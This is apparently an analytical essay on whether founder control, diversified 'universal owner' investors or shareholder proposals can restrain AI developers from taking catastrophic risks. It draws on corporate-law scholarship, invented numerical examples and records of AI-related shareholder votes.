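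A good record on ordinary accidents can also hide the risk of a disaster. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. According to Cohn and colleagues, managers under pressure to cut costs had dropped a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving rates of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions and other major accidents.

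Rare disasters are also hard to study when there are few companies. Suppose a shortcut gives each company that takes it a 1% chance of disaster every year. If all 868 companies in Caskey and Ozel's sample took it, they would have eight or nine disasters a year, and researchers would soon notice. If six AI developers took it and their risks were independent, the chance of no disaster in four years would be 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, so all six would probably save money and still look safe.

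The best reason to think that market pressure also increases rare risks is that the violations that rose at the coal mines were those least likely to cause an accident. A manager worried about this year's profit has more to gain from taking a risk that probably won't materialise while he is in charge. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a catastrophe that may never have happened before. But coal mining has a long record of fatal accidents, which government inspectors can use to judge which hazards matter. Inspectors seem to have restrained listed owners in particular. When the government moved inspection offices farther away, Gilje and Wittry found that violations rose at listed mines but not at private ones.

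A founder free from market pressure has less reason to hide such a risk, but he has no more past disasters to learn from than investors do. With each uneventful year, he and the investors may become more convinced that a shortcut is safe. He would pay for precautions only if he trusted a warning that his own experience seems to contradict.

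## The idiosyncratic vision theory and whether it covers caution

A founder may trust a warning or a business plan that he cannot persuade investors to believe. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, law professors Goshen and Hamdani (2016) defend founder control on the basis of such disagreements. They were writing about business strategy, though, and a founder who delays an AI model for safety may have a different aim from the entrepreneurs they had in mind.

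### Why an entrepreneur wants control

Goshen and Hamdani use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean a strategy that an entrepreneur sincerely believes will earn an above-market return, but whose value outsiders can't fully observe or verify. The entrepreneur may turn out to be wrong, and the strategy need not involve an invention. One of their examples is someone who opens a shoe shop on a street that already has ten because he thinks he can do better than the others.

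An entrepreneur who can't fund his plan himself has to bring in investors, and the plan then takes years to carry out. If early results disappoint, the cause could be laziness, incompetence, a temporary setback or bad luck. He usually knows which it is, but he also has a reason to make excuses, so investors can't just take his word. Even with the same facts, the two sides may disagree about the future. Investors who can dismiss him or close the business may therefore stop a good plan too early, which they can't do if he controls the votes. If the plan succeeds, everyone shares the profit in proportion to ownership, so the investors gain from having been unable to stop him.

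Goshen and Hamdani use Henry Ford's story to explain why entrepreneurs want control. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted to sell cars at once, while he insisted on perfecting the design, and they eventually shut the company down. At his second company, the investors replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed it Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Ford kept control of his third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani say the story does not prove entrepreneurs right, and Cadillac's success suggests that the investors who refused to wait were partly right too.

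### Vision or private benefits

Most earlier scholars explained founder control by private benefits, which a controller gets and other shareholders do not. He might make the company overpay for supplies from another business he owns, or he might enjoy the status. A milder version holds that investors should tolerate some private benefits in return for the controller's monitoring of managers. Goshen and Hamdani object that neither version explains why so many companies have controllers in the United States, where the law protects small shareholders well. They accept that private benefits motivate some controllers, but claim that even an entrepreneur who meant to take nothing extra would want control.

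It is hard to tell from a controller's behaviour which motive he has. Buyers usually pay more per share for a controlling stake than for ordinary shares, and economists have often treated the difference as a measure of private benefits. Goshen and Hamdani reply that the difference may reflect only the buyer's or seller's confidence in his own plans.

A Delaware case, *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), is open to both readings. The Carroll family controlled Katy Industries and had proposed to buy out the other shareholders at $25.75 a share. When a rival group offered $27.80 for every share, the family refused to sell. Gordon (2024), in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, infers that the family valued the private benefits of control at more than the rival's price. A committee of directors had already examined the family's offer, and Gordon reasons that it would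 probably have uncovered any special knowledge the family had of the company's worth. Goshen and Hamdani cite the same judgment to support a controller's right to keep control and pursue his plan.

The theory also fits some founders better than others. Goshen and Hamdani prefer a controller who owns around half the company or more, because he bears much of the cost of his own mistakes. They think a dual-class structure gives a controller just as much freedom to pursue a vision but carries high risks of mismanagement and self-enrichment, and they want the law to keep control tied to a large stake. Research they cite found that insiders at American dual-class companies own about 40% on average. Zuckerberg's stake in Meta and the combined stake of Anthropic's founders are much smaller. Using the theory to defend those companies means applying it where Goshen and Hamdani thought the risks to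 investors were greatest.

### Principal costs

In *Principal Costs*, Goshen and Squire (2017) define principal costs as the losses that arise when investors exercise control, whether through honest mistakes or self-interest. Agent costs are the corresponding losses when managers are in control.

They illustrate the mistakes with Mark, who hires Peggy, an expert, to manage his money because he knows little about finance. After a period of poor returns, she tells him the trouble is temporary. His lack of knowledge makes it hard for him to judge her explanation, so he may fire a good manager or keep a bad one. Peggy can foresee this, and she may protect herself by choosing only shares whose merits are easy to explain. A hired chief executive who wants to delay an AI model because of an ambiguous test result is in Peggy's position.

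Self-interest causes losses when investors want different things. For example, Peggy might manage a group's money in a project that takes several years to pay off. If Mark, one of the investors, needs his share back after a year and forces her to sell early, he hurts everyone else.

Moving control from investors to managers reduces principal costs and increases agent costs. In Goshen and Squire's example, if giving managers another 1% of the control cuts principal costs by $100 and raises agent costs by $50, the company is worth $50 more. The best division of control depends on the company. Goshen and Squire expect it to favour managers at complex technology companies such as Google and Facebook, where investors are most likely to misjudge what they see. They also predict that careful studies will find no consistent link between dual-class shares and company value.

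All of these costs are reductions in the company's value, so they don't include harm to outsiders. If shareholders forced a developer to hold back a profitable model and this spared the public a disaster, the lost profit would still count as a principal cost. Goshen and Squire ask lawmakers to presume that companies have chosen efficient structures unless there is a clear market failure. Serious harm to people outside the company is a textbook market failure, so we don't think the presumption extends to catastrophic AI risk.

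### Caution that pays

Some caution is a business strategy like any other. Suppose that a developer can release a model now or spend six months testing it, which would cost $300 million in lost profit. A hidden flaw would cost the company $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and the testing would catch it. The founder knows the engineers who are worried and puts the chance of a flaw at 10%. On his estimate the delay is worth

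0.10 × $5 billion − $300 million = $200 million

Investors have heard engineers worry before and put the chance at 4%. On their estimate the delay loses $100 million.

This case fully fits the idiosyncratic vision theory. Both sides want the company to make as much money as possible and disagree only about a probability, for which the break-even point is 6%. Control lets the founder go ahead with the testing. If his estimate is right and he owns 13.5% of the company, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, the delay is worth an average of $27 million to him and $173 million to the other shareholders. Customers who pay more for a developer they trust would also add to the gain. Ford's insistence on perfecting his design was this kind of caution.

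But the founder could equally be the optimist. If he puts the chance of a flaw at 4% while investors put it at 10%, the same votes let him release the model over their objections. Goshen and Hamdani would protect that decision too. They argue that courts should not interfere even when every other shareholder agrees that the controller is "hopelessly wrong" and sure to reduce the value of their shares. Their theory supports letting founders act on their beliefs, which makes caution more likely only when the founder is more worried than his investors.

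### Caution that costs shareholders money

Now suppose that the danger is a catastrophe. The same six-month delay, at the same cost of $300 million, reduces the chance of it by one in a thousand. The catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm to outsiders and wipe out the company, which is worth $200 billion. On average, the delay saves

- outsiders: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion
- the company: 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million

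The benefit to outsiders is more than thirty times the cost of the delay, but the company loses $100 million. The founder bears $13.5 million of that loss and the other shareholders bear $86.5 million.

Here the founder and his investors may agree on every estimate. Better information would not persuade investors who look only at this company's return, because it would confirm that the delay loses them money. The founder does not expect an above-market return, and there is no gain to share in proportion to ownership. The idiosyncratic vision theory therefore doesn't cover this decision, although it may well be the right one.

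The founder might still delay, out of conscience or to be remembered as responsible. Goshen and Hamdani deliberately leave such motives out of their theory. They class personal satisfaction, pride, fame and political power as non-pecuniary benefits, which only the entrepreneur enjoys. In their terms, a founder who gives up shareholders' money to protect strangers is consuming a private benefit of control. This label follows from counting only the return to shareholders, though it sounds perverse when lives are at stake.

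A sole owner who did the same would not raise this problem. *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024) starts with an owner who manages his own company and uses some of its value for his own satisfaction. The paper calls the resulting loss a "principal cost", though Goshen and Squire use the term differently. This owner is spending only his own money, whereas a founder with 13.5% is spending mostly other people's and so needs some further justification.

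One possibility is that the founder has a moral duty not to expose people to grave danger. That seems right to us, but a hired chief executive has the same duty, so it is no reason to prefer founders. Defenders of founders can add only that a founder is freer to act on it.

Another possible justification is consent. Goshen and Hamdani argue that people who buy into a controlled company have in effect ceded business judgment to the controller. That argument is stronger where a company warned buyers that it might put other aims ahead of their returns, as Anthropic did. But shareholders can consent only for themselves. A founder who warned buyers that he intended to take enormous risks would also have their consent, but not that of the other people exposed to those risks.

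Actual decisions will often mix the two kinds of caution, since a delay may protect both the company's reputation and the public. Founders also have good reason to describe any sacrifice as an investment that will pay off, and outsiders can't easily check whether it will. A delay that proves profitable is therefore weak evidence of what the same founder would do when caution cost him money.

### Who holds the controller to account

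After SpaceX listed in 2026, Sonnenfeld and Tian argued in Fortune that a controlling shareholder is "the exact cure" for Berle and Means's problem of managers who answer to nobody. They think the size of the controller's stake makes little practical difference, even if it falls to 15%.

They also oppose sunset clauses, which end a founder's extra votes after a fixed period such as seven or ten years. They report that more than half of the ten best-performing dual-class companies of the past two decades had controllers who stayed for over 20 years, and that all of those controllers did better after their first ten years than during them. This is weak evidence, because a company whose controller did badly in later years was unlikely to make the list.

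The cure works when the controller and the manager are different people. Sonnenfeld and Tian praise the family that controls Greif, which has a hired chief executive, and such a family can replace him if he fails. Zuckerberg and Musk are chief executives of the companies they control, so neither has a separate controlling shareholder to watch over him. Gordon writes that controllers may limit the costs managers impose on shareholders, but their own self-interest creates other costs. Goshen and Squire count a controlling shareholder as an agent, along with the directors and officers, and list overconfidence among the causes of agents' honest mistakes.

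Shareholders normally have two ways to discipline an agent. They can sue him for breaking his duties, for instance by enriching himself, or they can vote to replace the directors without having to prove anything. As Goshen and Squire explain, lawsuits work mainly against disloyalty, because judges are reluctant to decide whether a business decision was unwise. Votes are the main defence against incompetence. Dual-class shares still let outside investors sue but take away their power to vote the board out. This matters for AI because a founder who sincerely underestimates a model's danger has not been disloyal.

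Sonnenfeld and Tian accept that some controllers do not deserve their position. They criticise ageing founders who refuse to give up control, citing the legal battles of Sumner Redstone's last years at the media group Viacom, and controllers who treat the company's money as their own, citing Conrad Black at the newspaper publisher Hollinger. They want investors and boards to judge which leaders to trust with extra votes. Investors can do that when a company lists. If they change their minds ten years later, they can sell their shares, but the sale takes no money out of the company and leaves the founder in charge.

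### What the law allows

American companies can choose which state's corporate law governs them, and Delaware's has been the most influential. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder claimed that Meta's directors had to limit the harm Meta caused elsewhere in the economy, because most of its shareholders also owned shares in many other companies. A Delaware court rejected the claim.

Gordon agrees that nobody can compel a board to consider such harm, but he stresses that it may choose to. Delaware law does not require directors to maximise profit when doing so would cause harm they want to avoid. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally leave decisions to directors who are properly informed and have no conflict of interest.

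Courts give even a controller with his own aims considerable freedom, as long as he doesn't take more than his share of the money. In a 1971 case, the oil company Sinclair made a subsidiary it controlled pay out nearly all its profits, which left the subsidiary unable to expand. The court allowed it because every share received the same dividend. A safety delay that reduced the value of every share equally would probably have similar protection.

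Directors may not knowingly break the law to make more money, so a statute that required safety testing would bind a controlling founder too. But the judge in the Meta case, Vice Chancellor Laster, doubted that Delaware could go much further through its corporate law, since companies that disliked the result could incorporate in another state. His opinion also described how a company's founding documents could impose a wider duty on its directors. Gordon is content to let shareholders decide by vote. At Meta, an amendment imposing such a duty could not pass without Zuckerberg's votes.

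## What a founder and a diversified investor each gain or lose from AI risk

Since company law leaves a controlling founder largely free to decide how much risk an AI developer takes, his own gains and losses matter a great deal. Suppose he owns a fraction *x* of the company and is considering an action, such as releasing a model, that would change the company's value by Δ*V*. The action also gives him private benefits worth *B*, which may be negative if it would damage his reputation or trouble his conscience. If he weighs only his own payoff, he goes ahead when

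*x*Δ*V* + *B* > 0

In *Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2018) apply this reasoning to actions that make a company less valuable. They show that the controller still gains from such an action if the company's loss is smaller than *B*/*x*, his private benefit divided by his share of the company. If his private benefit is $100 million, a controller with 25% of the company comes out behind only if the company loses more than $400 million. With a 5% share, the company would have to lose more than $2 billion. For Zuckerberg, who owns about 13.5% of Meta, the limit would be about $740 million.

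Bebchuk and Kastiel include among private benefits the pleasure of running a larger company, the wish to stay on as chief executive after someone else could do the job better, and strategies that improve the controller's legacy or move the world in a direction he favours.

The same formula applies when caution costs the company money. A founder who would pay $100 million of his own money to avoid endangering strangers would accept a delay that cost a company like Meta up to $740 million. Defenders of founder control in AI have to assume that a founder's motives other than profit are mostly good, whereas critics of control through small stakes usually assume that such motives are selfish.

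### Control with a small stake

A hired chief executive faces the threat of removal, and a majority owner bears most of any loss he causes. A controller with a small stake has neither restraint, and Bebchuk and Kastiel think this makes his company especially risky for other investors.

Bebchuk and Kastiel use the term small-minority controller for someone who has secure control with 15% of the equity or less. Zuckerberg fits this definition, but Musk at SpaceX does not, and neither do Anthropic's seven founders combined. Among 122 American dual-class companies with controllers in 2017, Bebchuk and Kastiel found that 18.9% already had a small-minority controller. In 91.8% of the companies, the controller either had such a small stake or could sell down to one under the existing rules and keep control. In 30.3%, the controller could go as low as 5%.

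A founder's share of the votes can rise while his ownership falls. Larry Page and Sergey Brin owned 28% of Google's equity in 2004 and 11.9% in 2015, but their share of the votes rose from 32% to more than 55%. Early investors sold their ten-vote shares faster than the founders did, and each ten-vote share became a one-vote share when it was sold.

In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, approved a plan to issue non-voting shares that would have let Zuckerberg sell two thirds of his stake and keep control. He could then have owned about 4% of the company. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that a founder may want to sell shares so he can give most of his fortune to charity. Such a founder could end up with very little financial reason to run his company well.

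### Adding harm to outsiders

Neither the company's value nor the usual private benefits include harm to outsiders. Call the expected harm *H*, after subtracting any benefits that outsiders receive, and let λ be the weight the founder gives it, from zero for complete indifference to one if he cares about a stranger's dollar as much as his own. He goes ahead when

*x*Δ*V* + *B* − λ*H* > 0

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that companies should not always maximise their market value, because shareholders are ordinary people with ethical concerns and many would give up some profit to prevent a larger harm. Their model uses a similar weight, λ. A founder chooses between a clean action and a more profitable dirty one, and she chooses the clean one if λ is greater than the extra profit from the dirty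 action divided by the damage it does.

This condition doesn't depend on her ownership share, because Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for a share of the damage equal to their share of the company. That assumption makes sense for a small shareholder casting one vote among many, but it seems less natural for a controlling founder, who decides alone and may feel responsible for all the harm. If he does, caution is easier for him when his stake is small, because he gives up less profit.

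Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave good causes to individuals. Hart and Zingales reply that his advice works for charity but fails when individuals can't undo the damage a company causes. AI catastrophe is an extreme case, because a founder who profited from a dangerous release could not use the profits to undo the harm.

The model also partly supports founder control. People who had no part in a decision do not feel responsible for it, so they will pay full price for shares in a company that does harm. According to an account of the paper in ProMarket, a website on economics and business, if shareholders judge actions only by their consequences, companies will drift towards amoral behaviour unless something prevents hostile takeovers. A founder's voting majority prevents them. But Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on company policy so that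 their ethical concerns count, and at a founder-controlled company only the founder's vote would matter.

### Investors who own the whole market

A selfish investor may also have reason to care about outsiders if he owns shares in the companies that would suffer. A universal owner is an investor that holds a slice of nearly the whole economy, as the largest index funds do. The legal scholar Madison Condon argued in 2020 that such an owner should want to stop one company from harming the others whenever the damage exceeds that company's profit.

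Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, bases a similar argument on standard investment theory. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies need not worry much about any one of them failing, because the others will probably make up for it. But diversification doesn't protect against systematic risk, which threatens the whole market. Gordon therefore argues that fund managers should support shareholder proposals that reduce this risk. He adds that workers and consumers would benefit too, since harm across the economy also hurts them.

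Diversified investors are much less cautious than founders about risks that fall on a single company. In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, Gordon explains that they encourage companies to take bold risks with high expected returns, even if some go bankrupt. An AI developer that borrowed heavily to build data centres might alarm a founder whose whole fortune was in its shares, while a universal owner could accept the gamble. Their positions would reverse if the company's product threatened the rest of the market.

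The shareholder who sued Meta in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* also argued that this difference gave Meta's leaders a conflict of interest, because their wealth was concentrated in the company. The court answered that their holdings gave them good reason to serve Meta, but Gordon thinks the conflict is real.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Releasing a new model would add $50 billion to a developer's value, but it would also carry a 1% chance of destroying $12 trillion of value elsewhere in the stock market, an expected loss of $120 billion. The table shows each person's or fund's expected gain or loss, leaving out private benefits and conscience.

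| Who | Share of the developer's gain | Share of the expected loss elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with 13% of the developer and no other wealth | $6.5 billion | 0 | +$6.5 billion |
| Fund with 5% of every company | $2.5 billion | $6 billion | −$3.5 billion |
| Hired chief executive with 0.1% of the developer and no other wealth | $50 million | 0 | +$50 million |

The fund would oppose the release if the chance of disaster were more than about 1 in 240, whatever share of the market it held. In this simple version, the founder would favour the release at any probability of disaster. He has more reason to hesitate if the disaster would also destroy his company. Even then, if the company were worth $1.5 trillion, he would gain $4.55 billion on average from taking the 1% risk, and he would oppose the release only if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 30.

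Diversifying his wealth would not solve the problem, because he would have to own more than 5.4% of the rest of the market before he expected to lose money from the release. Conscience could change his decision more easily. If he felt responsible for only part of the harm, as Hart and Zingales assume, he would refuse if he cared about each dollar of other people's losses at least 42% as much as about his own. If he felt responsible for all of it, caring 5.4% as much would be enough.

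The hired chief executive would also profit from the release, so taking away a founder's extra votes still leaves the developer run by someone whose incentives resemble the founder's more than the fund's. The fund gains some power over that chief executive, but it has to notice the danger and use that power.

The fund's opposition also depends on what else the release would do. If it also made companies elsewhere more productive and added $200 billion to their value, the fund would expect to gain $6.5 billion, the same as the founder, even with the 1% risk unchanged. A universal owner who expected AI to raise profits across the economy might therefore want faster development.

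But if $30 billion of the developer's $50 billion gain came from taking business from rivals, the fund would gain only $20 billion. With no productivity gains elsewhere, its expected loss would grow to $5 billion. A fund that owned all the developers would have little reason to want them to compete for customers. Hart and Zingales warn that managers who maximise the combined value of many companies may also exploit their joint monopoly power, so consumers could face higher prices.

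### Whether funds would act on their losses

Index funds have enough votes to influence most large companies. ProMarket (2022) cites estimates that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are together the largest shareholder in 88% of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. But the funds' managers receive only a tiny part of what their clients gain. Suppose the manager in the worked example charges clients 0.05% of their assets a year. Preventing the expected loss of $3.5 billion would bring it about $1.75 million a year in extra fees. To earn that, it would need to find out about the release, judge the danger and risk a quarrel with an important company.

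Any investor who did this work would also be doing it mostly for others. Stopping the release would save the market $70 billion on average, and 95% of that would go to investors outside the fund. Rival managers would benefit without spending anything, so each manager has a reason to wait for another to act.

In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) studied the same problem for climate change, where the argument for universal owners is best developed. He concluded that people should have very modest expectations of index funds, partly because many polluters have powerful insiders. Insiders held more than 5% of the shares at two thirds of the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad global index. Controlling founders present a similar obstacle at most of the leading AI developers.

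Universal owners also bear only part of the harm. Tallarita notes that they lose money when large listed companies are harmed, but not when small businesses or consumers are. Their investments are concentrated in rich countries, too. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but account for only 8% of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds.

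Investors also tend to give less weight to the distant future. Tallarita reports that experts usually discount future climate damage by 1% to 3% a year, while the stock market's average rate is 7% or more. At 2%, $1 trillion of damage in 30 years counts as about $550 billion today, but at 7% only about $130 billion. This objection is weaker for AI if the danger is close, since $1 trillion of damage in five years would count as about $910 billion at 2% and $710 billion at 7%.

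A single fund company may also run funds with conflicting interests. Suppose it has a technology fund that owns 10% of the developer in the worked example and nothing else that the disaster would harm. The release would bring that fund an expected gain of $5 billion and the company's broad market fund an expected loss of $3.5 billion. Tallarita argues that managers with duties to both sets of clients would struggle to pursue an ambitious policy for either.

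Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, similarly doubts that such efforts would make diversified investors better off, given the practical difficulties. Even Gordon (2023) acknowledged, in a reply to two other critics, that present institutions and politics limit how deeply fund managers can engage with these risks. The worked example is therefore a good guide to what a universal owner's clients should want, but probably not to what their fund managers will do.

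### What founders want besides money

Defenders of founders can object that the worked example assumes the founder wants only money. He probably already has more than he could ever spend, so another $6.5 billion would hardly change his life. A 1% chance of disaster could matter to him much more if it threatened his family, his place in history or the goal he started the company to pursue.

These motives could easily outweigh the profit, but many of them can make a founder either more or less cautious. A founder who wants to be remembered as responsible may delay a release, while one who wants to be remembered as the inventor of superhuman AI may hurry. The law professors Dhruv Aggarwal and Ofer Eldar warn in *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that a founder may pursue a costly vision that increases his personal impact but exposes the company to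 excessive risk. Stock awards that a founder has yet to earn, such as Musk's at SpaceX, can also make growth more valuable to him than his current stake suggests.

The wish to survive is a more dependable reason for caution, but a hired chief executive and a fund's clients share it, since they would die in the same catastrophe. The founder's advantage is that he can act on his fear without losing his job. He will do so only if he believes warnings of catastrophe and thinks holding back would help. If he expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model anyway, holding back loses him the profit and leaves him almost as exposed. A universal owner could in principle press every developer to stop at once, which no single founder can do.

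### Losses that neither would count

Investors could lose at most the value of every company in the world. The harm from human extinction would be far greater, so a purely financial calculation leaves most of it out, although measuring that harm in dollars is crude.

Suppose that the release still adds $50 billion to the developer's value, but that the danger is now extinction. Suppose also that all the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion, and value each of eight billion lives at just $1 million, or $8,000 trillion in total. Leaving aside any other benefits of the release, the highest risk that each calculation would allow is:

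- founder, counting only his shares in a $1.5 trillion developer: 1 in 30
- universal owner, counting only its investments: 1 in 2,000
- the public, counting the lives of people now alive: 1 in 160,000

The universal owner's risk limit is much lower than the founder's, but still 80 times higher than the public's. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, both would profit on average from a release that the public should refuse. Counting the people who would have lived in later centuries would lower the acceptable risk further.

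## What institutional investors have done about AI risk

A universal owner's potential losses in an AI disaster matter only if its fund managers act on the danger. Since about 2022 large investors have written to AI companies, met their managers and voted on dozens of proposals. They have asked almost entirely for information about ordinary harms, such as misinformation, misuse of data and surveillance.

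### How a campaign runs

Investor stewardship, meaning shareholders' efforts to change a company's conduct, usually starts in private. A fund writes to the company and asks for a meeting. If the company doesn't respond adequately, the fund can vote against directors or executive pay at the annual meeting, or put a proposal to the other shareholders. A federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, requires a company to print an eligible shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement. An investor who has held $2,000 of shares for three years can therefore reach every other shareholder without paying for the mailing.

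The company may offer shareholders something in return for withdrawing the proposal. Comcast, for example, agreed to disclose more about its use of AI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholders push for big tech to report on human rights risks*. A company may also try to exclude the proposal, often by arguing that it interferes in day-to-day management. If the proposal goes to a vote, the board usually recommends voting against it, and two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, advise their clients how to vote. Most proposals are only requests, so a board can ignore one even if it wins a majority.

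In 2026, Alphabet investors proposed a report on whether governments could use Google's products for surveillance, censorship or targeting. After Alphabet opposed the proposal, they wrote to ask for a meeting with management, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed the proposal before the vote. According to Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026), the investors who proposed it did not expect to win but hoped the pressure would lead to a proper review.

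### Norway's fund and the ethical AI coalition

Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and is as close to a universal owner as any single investor. In August 2023 its chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Smith Ihenacho, set out what it expected of companies on AI in *Responsible artificial intelligence*. They hold boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. They want companies to explain how they trained and tested their systems, let independent parties verify and audit them, and put extra controls on any that pose particularly severe risks. They also support comprehensive regulation, and say that a diversified investor would benefit from it.

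These expectations come closer to addressing catastrophic AI risk than most investors' requests, because they cover human control of AI and severe harm to society. But they set no level of danger at which a developer should hold back a model, and no penalty for a board that fails to meet them. The fund also wants companies to use AI. In an interview carried in The Star's *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023), Tangen said that firms that ignored it "would disqualify themselves as being complete morons". A year later Smith Ihenacho said that boards still had a lot to learn about the technology, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). The fund's two aims, quick adoption and careful boards, may conflict when a company decides whether to release a powerful model.

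The largest joint campaign is a coalition set up in 2022 by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that rates companies on their social impact. It began with 32 investors, who asked 44 technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. By November 2025 it had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion. The investors now also ask companies who oversees AI, how they apply their principles and whether they assess AI's effects on human rights.

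According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), 19 of the 44 companies published their first AI principles within a year and a half. Some told the coalition privately that its pressure had led them to publish, or to publish sooner. Others would probably have published anyway, since ChatGPT appeared two months after the campaign began and made AI a public issue for every technology company. The Alliance calls such principles a safe, high-level disclosure, and it found far less evidence that companies had put them into practice.

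Of the 76 companies that the coalition had approached by November 2025, 52 responded and 31 agreed to a meeting. The largest were the hardest to reach. Microsoft gave investors detailed information and access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer, but Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta offered little or nothing. Amazon and Apple have no controlling shareholder, yet they were no more open than Alphabet and Meta, which their founders control. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, stopped engaging after a productive conversation in 2024. Size and commercial strength seem to matter at least as much as voting structure.

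### Votes at companies without a controller

Microsoft, Apple and Amazon offer a fairer test of dispersed investors than Meta and Alphabet, where the founders' votes defeat proposals they oppose. The table lists eleven proposals about AI and related technology that reached a vote at the three companies. The 2025 Microsoft results come from GeekWire, and those for Amazon from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reported that the 2025 proposal at Apple won more support than any other that year, but gave no percentage.

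| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI risks, including misinformation | about 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on the company's use of AI | 37.5% |
| Apple, 2025 | Report on the ethics of acquiring and using data for AI | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records | over 27% |
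| Microsoft, December 2025 | Assessment of whether its checks stop customers misusing AI and cloud services | over 26% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | More openness about using customer data to train AI | over 13% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on climate risks from AI tools used by oil and gas companies | 8.75% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Two proposals on censorship, including by AI content moderation | under 1% each |
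| Amazon, 2026 | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 18.4% |
| Amazon, 2026 | An AI advisory council focused on workers | almost none |

Support of 20% or 30% is a respectable result for a new proposal that management opposes. It can embarrass a board but can't force it to act. In the clearest case of a company making concessions, Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its human rights impact after shareholders complained about its sales to government agencies, and it published the detailed findings.

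Investors had less to do with a more costly step that Microsoft took in September 2025, when it cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud services. Microsoft acted after finding evidence to support a report in The Guardian that the unit was using the services to surveil Palestinian civilians. Shareholders may have added to the pressure beforehand, but the newspaper found the problem, and the shareholder vote on customer misuse came three months later.

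The campaign has since grown. In October 2026 an order of Catholic sisters and 55 other shareholders had a similar proposal on the ballot for Microsoft's meeting of 8 December. They held more than $300 million of shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's group, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The board again recommended voting against it.

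### What the proposals were about

None of the eleven proposals was specifically about catastrophic AI risk. Two concerned misuse by governments or other customers, two concerned data, two the climate and two censorship. The other three dealt with misinformation, workers and Apple's use of AI in general. A report on AI risks could have covered catastrophe, but the 2023 proposal at Microsoft focused on misinformation and its consequences.

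Shareholders filed proposals on similar subjects at founder-controlled companies. Arjuna Capital, the investment firm behind the 2023 proposal at Microsoft, filed misinformation proposals at Meta and Alphabet (Fortune, 2024). Alphabet's version received 17.61% of the vote, according to *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*, an entry in the database of PRI, an investor network. Another proposal, about AI bias against religious and political views, received 0.46%, according to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*.

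Some investors do mention larger dangers. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, says on its page *Artificial Intelligence* that even the leading developers acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential" risks. But in the proposals it has filed at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, it asks how much revenue AI brings in and how much the companies need to earn a competitive return on their spending. Open MIC's *'Existential Risks': AI Anxiety Fueling Stream of Shareholder Proposals* refers to existential risks in its title, but the proposals it describes were requests for reports on misinformation.

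The rules on shareholder proposals partly explain why investors' requests have been modest. Apple tried to exclude a proposal that asked only for a report on AI and its long-term energy strategy by calling it micromanagement, so a proposal to delay a model would almost certainly meet the same objection. Investors also win votes more easily for proposals about a harm that has already happened and might cost the company money. But these rules don't limit private letters or published expectations, and there too investors have concentrated on principles, oversight and human rights.

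Better general oversight could help with catastrophic risk even if nobody mentioned that risk. In 2026 a shareholder asked Alphabet to make the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, and the proposal received 3.7% of the vote. Glass Lewis suggests that investors prefer to leave such arrangements to the board unless someone identifies a clear problem, and that they may worry about overloading audit committees. That deference makes sense for most companies, but a clear problem may appear too late to prevent a catastrophe.

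### The 2026 voting season

Investor support for shareholder proposals on AI fell in 2026. Average support across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta dropped from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Across the American market, shareholders had filed 18 AI proposals by the end of June and voted on 13, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026). Average support for those 13 was 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier. The proposals covered subjects including data centres, privacy, misinformation and the workforce.

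The fall in average support since 2025 overstates the change in investors' views, because the mix of proposals also changed. Support for the climate proposal at Amazon fell only from 20.1% to 18.4%. Support for a proposal on the sources of AI training data rose slightly at Meta, from 9.9% to 10.2%, and barely changed at Alphabet. New proposals that hardly anyone supported, such as the one for a workers' council at Amazon, lowered the average.

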